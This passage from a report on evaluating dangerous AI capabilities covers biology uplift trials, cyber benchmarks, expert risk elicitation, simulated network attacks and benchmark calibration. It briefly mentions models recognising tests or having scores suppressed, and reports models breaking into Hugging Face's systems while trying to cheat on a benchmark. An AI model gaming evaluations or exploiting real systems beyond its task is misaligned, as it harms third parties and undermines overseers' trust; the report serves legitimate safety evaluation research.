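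The Los Alamos team recommends that trials use a task that hardly anyone can complete without AI, because a task that most people can already do leaves no room to show uplift. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. When hardly anyone in either group finishes, the comparison rests on a handful of people. Measuring intermediate steps helps, and the Los Alamos team suggests letting participants attempt each part of a procedure even if they failed the part before it.

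The UK AI Security Institute also says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a language model. This result measures uplift only if we also know how often similar people succeed without one.

### Why high scores didn't become completed experiments

The Active Site trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit, so part of the gap is only apparent. But models raised novices' scores about fivefold on the virology test, while the trial's pooled estimate makes even a threefold benefit on a typical laboratory task unlikely. Although the two figures measure different things, the difference between them is too large to attribute to chance alone.

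The most familiar explanation is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the manual and visual skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. This explanation fits the trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. It also fits an early version of the Los Alamos pilot, in which a model gave volunteers confident instructions to press red buttons on machines that had none.

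The pattern of successes doesn't fit nearly as well with the idea that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but novices did much better at it than expected. It was also the core task on which the models seemed to help most in percentage points. The models didn't raise completion of the cloning task, which depends more on analysing sequences and choosing the right components on a screen. If manual skill were the main obstacle, we would expect the models to help more with cloning than with cell culture.

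A better explanation for cloning is that the models gave bad advice. Participants' transcripts show that the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Model users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reported a fuller analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. It also found frequent incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. In the paper's main example, a mid-2025 model makes the wrong recommendations for an assembly task and a 2026 model makes the right ones.

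One reason models that beat virologists on a test could advise beginners so badly is that the models' absolute scores were still low. Another is that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the facts that matter, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and then recognise whether the answer makes sense. Zhang and colleagues' participants started from a well-formed question, which may be why they gained so much more.

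Benchmarks can come closer to the novice's situation. The UK AI Security Institute has questions that combine photographs with wording a beginner would use. Models overtook experts on these in mid-2025 too, so more natural questions don't automatically produce lower scores. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. Neither approach tests whether a novice would think to collect the relevant observation.

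Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might be the easiest way for a beginner to explain a problem. Usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Between the second and eighth weeks, model users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone, which also suggests that novices left a lot of the models' capability unused.

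People who used the models more didn't clearly do better. For cell culture, the odds ratio was 1.39 for heavier use (interval 0.71 to 2.73) and 0.95 for uploading more images (0.59 to 1.52). The UK AI Security Institute, however, reports that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither finding shows how heavier use would affect a given person's results. Someone may ask more questions because they are diligent or because they are stuck, and these would bias the comparison in opposite directions. To measure the effect, researchers would need to randomise training, for example by showing half of the model users how to photograph their work and question the answers.

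Of these explanations, bad advice has the strongest direct evidence, at least for cloning. It is also the problem newer models are most likely to fix. A lack of manual skill would protect against misuse for longer, so developers shouldn't assume that it was the main reason for the 2025 result.

### Whether to rely on benchmarks or on people

Since the trial and the benchmarks disagree, it is tempting to discard the benchmarks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues against this. SecureBio staff helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, so they have an interest in the question, but they concede a good deal to the critics. The essay ranks four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

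1. theoretical arguments that AI could increase biological risk
2. tests of models on a computer, including benchmarks and questioning by experts
3. uplift studies in real laboratories
4. actual incidents or near-misses involving AI.

The strongest evidence would come from an actual attack. Even then, investigators might struggle to show that the attacker needed AI, particularly if the attacker already had some training. Uplift studies are the best evidence anyone can deliberately collect, but benchmarks are the best available in the weeks before a release. SecureBio compares benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug development, which are more informative than theory and much cheaper than clinical trials.

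The essay acknowledges that a developer could suppress a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities while its real capability grows, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. Practical usefulness can also jump suddenly while scores rise smoothly, as happened with coding agents. Most importantly for this report, SecureBio accepts that nobody understands the link between scores and potential harm very well.

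Its strongest practical argument, which Ho and Berg also make, is that a low score is good evidence of little added risk. This was a good argument when models did worse than experts. Righetti points out that models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer give the reassurance that made them useful. Harder tests might restore it for a while. Without harder tests, a benchmark can show that a new model is better than the last one, but not whether either is dangerous.

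*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues the opposite, that testers should measure what people can do with a model rather than what the model outputs. Benchmarks usually test a model one question at a time, while a real user can argue, follow up and try again for weeks. Red-teamers typically stop once the model produces something harmful, without checking whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine. The paper recommends comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison and found that novices using the models did worse than the models alone.

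The paper's main measure is the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. This rule is risky for small studies. If unaided novices succeed 6.6% of the time, as in Active Site's internet group, there is about a 50% chance that none of ten would succeed. A single success in the model group would then count as infinite uplift, even if the model had no effect.

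Its advice on sample size is more useful. It says that researchers should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would worry them, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it. By that standard, the Active Site trial was large enough to detect a fivefold effect, which would have meant about 33% of the model group finishing, but far too small to detect a twofold one. Whether the trial was adequate therefore depends on a judgement about risk that can't be settled with statistics.

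The paper also says that a non-significant result should be followed by an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole plausible range of effects lies within limits chosen beforehand. The trial's upper bound of 2.62 would pass if the limit were a fivefold increase, but fail if it were a doubling. A developer that cites a trial as evidence of safety should state which limit it is using.

The Los Alamos team cares less about statistical power than about detailed records of how people use the models and where they fail. Such records would be weak evidence that a model is safe, but researchers need them to improve the benchmarks.

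### Using occasional trials to improve cheap tests

SecureBio proposes looking for *correlates of uplift*, benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. The name comes from vaccine research, where a blood measurement that predicts protection can save researchers from waiting to see who falls ill. The procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. During a laboratory trial, researchers record what participants ask the models, what the models answer, and what happens next.
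2. They identify the points where advice rescued an experiment or sent it wrong.
3. They find or write benchmark tasks that test the same points.
4. They check whether models that give people more help in the laboratory also score higher on those tasks.
5. They use the tasks to estimate the uplift from new models until the next trial.

The Los Alamos team makes a similar proposal for a benchmark that includes video, images and sound, so that it resembles what a person at the bench would show the model. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues partly implements this approach by identifying harmful advice in the old transcripts and comparing it with a newer model's recommendations.

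The fourth step is the difficult one. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial can't show which model helped more. It gives one estimate of uplift for a whole generation of models, and a single point isn't enough to fit a relationship between benchmark scores and uplift. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which need evidence from many trials. A future trial could speed up progress by assigning some participants to an older model and others to a newer one, although each group would have to be large enough to measure the difference.

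Better advice at one point also doesn't prove that a participant would have finished the task, because the conversation would then have gone differently and the participant could have made new mistakes. A benchmark built from transcripts can include only problems that people mentioned to the model, so it would miss a contaminated sample that nobody noticed.

Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover each release in between. One trial could test several models together, and its results would show whether developers should still rely on the benchmarks as much. He adds that the plan works only if developers can reverse their decisions. If a trial shows that a hosted model helps novices more than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, but it can't do that with a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The plan also fails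 if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable.

Righetti puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. SecureBio estimates that a typical benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Developers can then run it on each new model for a fraction of the original cost. Righetti replies that models beat most benchmarks within months, which makes the yearly costs more comparable. That is a fair point if the purpose is to show that models fall short of experts, but a benchmark can still track progress after models have passed the experts.

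Two trials a year at the original price would cost $3.8 million, which is little compared with what AI companies spend on training. Trials large enough to detect a doubling would cost more, nearly $8 million each if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants. That figure is probably too high, because Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such studies, since this one took the full attention of a team of four for more than a year. SecureBio expects researchers might manage one trial a year.

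Even a regular series of trials would lag behind model releases. Four frontier models came out during the Active Site trial. Participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 of 39, too late for either to make much difference. The results appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended. If a new trial ran every six months with the same delay, the latest published result would always describe models that participants had used six months to a year earlier.

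This delay matters more for reassuring results than for worrying ones. If a trial finds that a model helps novices substantially, later models will probably help at least as much, unless their safeguards prevent it. But when a trial finds little help, the next model may already provide more. Righetti therefore argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because reliable ones can take months to build.

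Active Site plans to repeat its trial and wants to extend the method to people with more training. Developers also worry about groups other than novices. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one step might gain more than a novice from the same model, since they can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer. Teams of experts working on something new would be even harder to study, because researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists, decide what counts as success without an established procedure, and supervise work that could be dangerous. Righetti recommends starting pilot studies of expert uplift now, before the results are urgently needed.

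## Cyber challenge scores against expert risk estimates and simulated attacks

Active Site could measure what novices achieve with a model because the virus they tried to produce was harmless. Cyber security researchers can't let volunteers break into real companies, so they have tried two other ways to find out what a cyber challenge score means. They have asked specialists how much a model with a given score would help a criminal, and they have given models a much harder test, a simulated attack on a whole network.

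The scores come from "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player has to find a weakness in a deliberately flawed system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program can check the flag, which avoids most of the grading problems that affect biology answers. Cybench, a widely used benchmark, has 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions and records each one's *first solve time*, the time the fastest human team needed. These times range from a few minutes to more than 24 hours. Models that fail the quicker challenges rarely solve the slower ones, so the slowest challenge a model can solve is a fair summary of its ability on the benchmark.

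### Five challenges and one step of an attack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ran a pilot to turn these scores into probabilities. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, started from a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a large American company. They break the risk down roughly as follows:

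expected yearly harm = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at three steps, and the pilot covered only one of them, developing and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. Because the factors are multiplied, a rise from 25% to 50% would double the expected harm if nothing else changed.

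Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench challenges relevant to this step, with first solve times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each, they asked cyber security experts to estimate the group's chance of success with a model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder. The experts had to assume that the group had already completed the earlier step and could get past the model's safeguards.

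The workshop followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert reads about the challenge and writes down an estimate with brief reasons (7.5 minutes in the pilot).
2. The experts look at each other's estimates and discuss them with a moderator (5 minutes). The purpose is to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, so they don't have to agree.
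3. Each expert gives a revised estimate (2.5 minutes).
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

Of the 20 experts Murray and colleagues invited, nine attended and seven answered every question. Two of the seven turned out to have misread the question, so the organisers excluded their answers. That left five complete sets, plus partial answers from two people who had to leave halfway through. The experts worked in two separate groups. Averaging the revised estimates that Murray and colleagues published gives:

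| First solve time of the hardest challenge the model can solve | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

At the time, the best models could reliably solve most challenges with first solve times up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues conclude that such models raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

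The second range understates how much the experts disagreed. For the hardest challenge, the three remaining members of Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both answered 38%. Nobody gave a figure near the average of 58%, which depends on how many people from each group stayed. With two people from Group A and three from Group B, it would have been about 51%. In the risk estimate, Group B's 38% would multiply the expected harm by 1.5, and Group A's average of 72% would multiply it by 2.9.

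Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. Group B argued that a challenge isolates one problem, while a real operation involves many problems that affect each other. It also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

The pilot may contain something closer to two independent opinions than five. The organisers had split up colleagues from the same organisation and put people from the public and private sectors in both groups, so we would expect a mixture of views in each. On the first challenge, the two groups' initial estimates overlapped. On the second, all four people in Group A started higher than all three in Group B. They gave these estimates before discussing the second challenge but after discussing the first. If the groups were interchangeable, a separation this complete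 would happen only about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence, but it fits Murray and colleagues' account that each group converged on its own rationale. Collecting initial estimates for all five challenges before any discussion would have shown how much of the split came from the discussion.

The question was also too vague. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the challenge every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates because the challenges came in order of difficulty. First solve time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. One expert gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute challenge than for the 42-minute one, because the longer challenge seemed more tedious but less creative.

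### Estimates for whole attacks

In December 2025, SaferAI published a much larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and estimated every term in the formula rather than a single step as before. It used Cybench for some terms and BountyBench for others. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them.

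Murray and colleagues approached 43 cyber security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which made about 50 estimates per expert. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts made their estimates in their own time, discussed them in an online workshop, and then revised them. Murray and colleagues say that a study like this takes weeks or months, compared with two hours for the pilot.

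To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from that expert's range for each quantity, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible losses. Drawing all the values for each loss from one expert preserves any tendency that expert has to be consistently optimistic or pessimistic.

The experts differed less about probabilities than about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts can be. Their estimates of the other three quantities also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable models, which matter most.

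Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they recognised that they might be wrong. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

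The mean simulated loss was above the upper quartile, so more than three quarters of the simulated losses were below the mean. The mean therefore mostly reflects a minority of very high estimates.

Having the experts estimate the other eight scenarios would have taken far more of their time, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware scenario, where both kinds of estimate exist, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that the human experts estimated could be more than ten times as large as the model's. The estimates are multiplied together, so the differences compound. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would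 be only about 3% of what it should be.

The best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased them in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. Claude's output attributed the decreases to the possibility that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Some of the decrease was an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This removed some of the very large losses from the calculation and lowered the mean, so the count of seven out of nine reflects how Claude expresses uncertainty as well as how AI affects crime.

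Closer agreement between the model and the human experts would have been only weak evidence that the model's estimates were accurate, because nobody had checked the experts' estimates either. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data links benchmark scores to these quantities, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their calculations also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that companies adopt no new defences in response, and both assumptions tend to raise the estimated risk. For now, the list of quantities on which the experts disagree is probably more useful than the estimates themselves, because it shows where better measurements would help most.

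### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took the other approach and built a harder test. A *cyber range* is a simulated network for practising attacks, and AISI's main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to reach protected data. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a model gets credit for partial progress. The model works alone with standard security tools and can use up to 100 million tokens.

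The results below come from three AISI publications: AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
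| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, reported in May 2026 | up to 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, reported in May 2026 | up to 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

The number of completed attempts is a fairly crude measure. Three completions in ten attempts has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten has one of about 26% to 88%, so the difference between three and six could easily be chance. But the newer version's six completions are clearly better than Opus 4.6's none in ten. AISI also reports that the newer version finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier version had never finished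 it. There is therefore good reason to think the newer version is more capable, but ten attempts at one network aren't enough to tell by how much.

More attempts would improve the estimate for this network but wouldn't show how a model performs on others. AISI has published detailed results for only two ranges, and one network could happen to suit a particular model. Failures can also be hard to interpret. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems, so the result didn't show whether it could attack industrial equipment.

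The average number of steps completed uses more of the data, but steps aren't equal units of progress. The best run in AISI's first paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%), so the last ten steps would take longer than the first 22. These hours are uncertain, because AISI's later posts put the whole attack at about 20 hours.

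The score also depends on the token budget. AISI found that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Users don't need any particular skill to do this, since they only have to pay for a longer run. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so its result is a lower bound on what it can do, even on this network.

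A longer run isn't very expensive. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the cost of a full run at about $85 for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so ten attempts cost less than $1,000. Experts had to build the range, but AISI can reuse it for every new model.

The simulation is still much easier than a real attack. It has no active defenders and lacks much of the defensive software that companies use. The model starts inside the network and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also deliberately built weaknesses into the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

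If a model can't finish an undefended cyber range with a large budget, it probably couldn't finish a similar defended one unaided, although a skilled person might still help it past the point where it gets stuck. Once models can finish the undefended range, the main uncertainty is whether they could also finish a defended one.

### Where the short challenges stand now

Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models. In its April 2026 system card (safety report) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a 100% success rate on 35 of the 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each. It left out the other five because of technical constraints. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about leading models. It also corrected some earlier scores after finding that the grader had marked successful answers as wrong, so even tests with simple right answers need occasional checks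 by hand.

Opus 4.6 had already scored 100% on Cybench, according to *Section 3*, a transcription of the charts in the system card. Mythos Preview has the same score, so Cybench does not distinguish the two models. On AISI's range, however, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times.

This also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some people doubted Anthropic's warnings about Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 performed about as well on various cyber benchmarks. Saturated benchmarks could hide a difference, but GPT-5.5 also matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber range, which each model completed in three of ten attempts. The sceptics may have been right that the two models were similar, but so few attempts could easily miss a moderate difference.

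AISI's own short challenges are close to the same limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. To keep results comparable over time, AISI often allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, one fortieth of what it allows on the range. Without this cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the newest models can handle. The capped score understates what an attacker with more tokens could do.

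Short challenges can also overstate a model's ability to carry out a long attack. In July, AISI compared the two kinds of test on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. The best of them, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind leading closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range. On the range, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The difference was larger for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before V4-Pro.

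AISI treats the results from its ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan. This matters for predicting risk because an attacker who takes over the planning might get much further with a model that has the skills but loses track of the plan.

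The range may soon no longer distinguish between the best models. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the full simulation in AISI's July results. AISI had reported the first completed attempt about three months earlier. It is working on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but the current ones still lack defenders, according to its July post.

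### Whether the simulation settles the experts' disagreement

The range results bear on an argument that divided the experts in SaferAI's pilot. Group B thought that solving isolated challenges is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a long operation where problems affect one another. Opus 4.6's results support this view, because it had a perfect Cybench score but completed only half of the attack's steps on average. Mythos Preview's results make the argument look weaker, since it had the same Cybench score and sometimes finished the whole attack. If the two models differ in how much they help a criminal, neither group's estimate can be right for both. A Cybench score of 100% is not enough to determine a single probability.

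Group B also argued that few criminals could use a model effectively. This now seems less of an obstacle than it did in 2025, because AISI used a fairly simple set-up and got better results just by allowing more tokens.

But the range doesn't test the pilot's estimates. It mostly covers what happens after an attacker has gained access, which is the last of the three steps in SaferAI's scenario, while the pilot's estimates were for the second step. It also tests a model working alone, whereas the experts estimated what a criminal group could do with a model's help. The group might do better because people can correct the model's mistakes, or worse because they give it bad instructions. The range also doesn't measure the other terms in SaferAI's formula, such as how many groups would attempt an attack or how much damage they would do. For those terms, expert judgement is still the only way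 to turn a score into an estimate of harm.

A real incident provides some evidence about attacks on defended systems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cyber security benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models had to exploit at least three previously unknown weaknesses in the two companies' systems. Epoch AI argues that expert assessments and benchmarks had already suggested leading models could do this.

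The incident makes it harder to dismiss the simulations as unrealistic, because it involved working systems that nobody had designed for a test. It doesn't provide a success rate, because there is no count of failed attempts. It is also weak evidence about how criminals would use such models, because no criminal directed them and one of them wasn't available to the public.

### What would check the expert estimates

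The most direct check would be an uplift study of the step the experts were asked about. Teams with roughly the skills of a criminal group would attempt that step in a closed environment. Murray and colleagues recommend such studies in both papers but note that some attackers, such as the most capable states, are practically impossible to imitate.

A fairly small study could show which group of experts was closer. Group A expected a success rate of about 72% with a model that solves the hardest challenge, and Group B expected 38%. By the usual formulas, about 16 teams with such a model would be enough to distinguish these rates with 80% power. If Group B is right, showing that the model helps at all would take around 200 teams with it and 200 without, because the expected success rate without a model is 25%. That 25% is also a forecast, so the study would need a group without a model in any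 case. Before the study began, the organisers would also have to specify the details that confused the experts, such as the time limit and the strength of the defences, and ask for new estimates under those conditions.

The Active Site trial is a reason to do this soon, because forecasters and specialists expected models to help novices far more than the trial found. Cyber security experts may be better judges of their own field, particularly since models can act directly on a computer without needing anyone's manual skill, but nobody has tested whether these experts are better.

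A cheaper check would be to ask experts to predict the results of AISI's upcoming tests. Before each new model's results come out, they could see its scores on short challenges and estimate how many steps it will complete on the cyber range. After several models, the organisers would know which experts tend to be right and whether their uncertainty intervals are too narrow, and could give the more accurate experts more weight. This would test how well experts judge a model's technical ability, but those who do that well could still be wrong about how criminals behave.

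If AISI ran the same model on the same simulated network with and without defenders, the difference would show how much the missing defences inflate the current results. Experts could then start their estimates from a success rate observed under realistic conditions instead of guessing one from a set of puzzles.

Estimates of the number of attackers and the cost of attacks can only be checked against records of real crime, which are poor. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers reveal little about their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks or never notice them. A recorded rise in losses could also have causes unrelated to AI. The records might still expose a very bad estimate. If the experts had predicted a tenfold increase in ransomware losses, and reported losses barely changed after criminals had had capable models for several years, the prediction would be hard to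 defend.

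## Predicting an expensive result for a new model from its cheap scores

A developer could use a regression, instead of expert predictions, to estimate how a new model will do in a simulated attack or a laboratory trial. The developer would fit a line to the models that have both a cheap score and an expert assessment, then use it to predict the assessment of a new model that has only a cheap score.

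Predicting a new model's result in an intensive assessment is much harder than correcting an autograder, where 100 expert grades of the model's own answers provide 100 data points. For the prediction, each intensively assessed model is a single data point, even if its assessment took 150 novices eight weeks, and there is no data point for the new model.

### A line through five models

Suppose five models have taken a cheap biology test, and laboratory trials have measured how many novices complete a task with each model's help:

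| Cheap score | Assessed success rate | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5% | 5% |
| 40 | 12% | 11% |
| 50 | 14% | 17% |
| 60 | 25% | 23% |
| 70 | 29% | 29% |

The best-fitting line is

success rate = 0.61 × cheap score − 13.5

It accounts for 96% of the variation in the success rates (an R² of 0.96). For a new model that scores 85, it predicts 38%. The 95% prediction interval, which should contain the new model's result 19 times out of 20, runs from about 28% to 49%. Its half-width is

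t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/D)

where n is the number of calibration models, s is the typical scatter around the line (2.2 points), d is the new model's distance from the average cheap score (35 points), and D is the sum of the calibration models' squared distances from that average (1,000). The multiplier t is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96, because five models leave little information for estimating the scatter. The result is 10.7 points. For a new model with a score of 50, it would be 7.5.

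The interval also assumes that the relationship stays linear above a score of 70, where there is no data. The relationship can't be linear everywhere, because the line predicts negative success rates for scores below 22. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0% and 100%, fits the five points almost as well (R² of 0.94) but predicts 50%, just outside the line's interval. If the capability threshold were 45%, the choice of curve would determine whether the model was predicted to cross it. Five points are too few to show which curve is right, and a quadratic regression, which allows for a simple bend, gives an interval from about 6% to 75%.

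Real data would probably be noisier. If each trial had 77 novices using the model, as the Active Site trial did, a measured success rate of 25% would have a standard error of about five points, more than twice the scatter in the example. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) fitted a line through 34 real models to predict their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from their scores on SWE-bench Verified. The correlation was 0.72, and the 95% prediction interval was ±16.2 points. Adding more models would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all of its width comes from the scatter of individual models around the line.

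### PACE: 100 cheap items in place of an agent benchmark

No one has run enough laboratory trials to fit such a line for biology, or to test SecureBio's proposed correlates of uplift. Researchers have tried something similar with agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. These benchmarks are expensive, though far cheaper than a laboratory trial. One run of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $600 at the prices given in *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method predicts a model's score on such a benchmark from 100 cheap items that don't involve agents, at less than 1% of the cost.

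They used 14 models, four agent benchmarks and a pool of nearly 60,000 items from 19 cheap benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, the method works roughly like this:

1. It ranks the cheap items by how closely their scores order the calibration models in the same way as the agent benchmark does.
2. It makes another ranking that also favours items with a large share in the main patterns of the models' scores across the whole pool.
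3. It takes the top items from both rankings until it has 100.
4. It condenses each set of scores into a few dimensions, fits a regression to each, and blends the two predictions.

An agent benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so a model's score is partly luck. Song and colleagues therefore resampled the tasks many times and fit the regression to all the resulting scores. This cut the average error from 4.57 to 3.80 points.

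To test the method, they left out one model at a time, chose the items and fitted the regression using the other 13, and compared the prediction with the missing model's real score:

| Agent benchmark | What it tests | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Web research and tool use | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
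| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing software using images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |

With so few models, it is essential to test predictions on models left out of the fitting. Even if none of the 60,000 items were related to the agent benchmark, a few hundred would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with it across 13 models by luck. Song and colleagues also tried Lasso, a standard method that chooses the items and their weights together. On GAIA, its average error was 0.02 points for the models used to fit it and 8.62 points for the left-out models, so reporting only the first figure would make a practically useless calibration look nearly perfect.

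The average error can also be misleading. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but the weakest rank correlation, which suggests that the 14 models' scores are so close together that almost any guess would be nearly right. On that benchmark, Lasso could hardly rank the left-out models (a correlation of 0.15), yet its average error was only 2.82 points. Anyone reporting such a method should compare its error with the error from guessing the other models' average.

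The test is probably also easier than predicting a new model, because five of the eight companies contributed more than one model. Leaving out GPT-5.2 Codex, for example, still leaves GPT-5.2. Adding cheap items doesn't make up for having few models. Going from 100 items to 400 reduced the average error only from 3.80 points to 3.30, and the error rose again at 500. Song and colleagues say the main limitation is that the calibration models have to resemble future ones, and they recommend updating the calibration models periodically.

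A bigger limitation for safety purposes is that PACE predicts scores on another benchmark, not an expert's verdict. Even a perfect prediction of a SWE-bench Verified score would not close the gap METR found between passing tests and satisfying maintainers. Repeating the exercise with a laboratory trial for each of 14 models would cost about $27 million if each trial cost as much as the Active Site trial.

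### When the new model is stronger than the old ones

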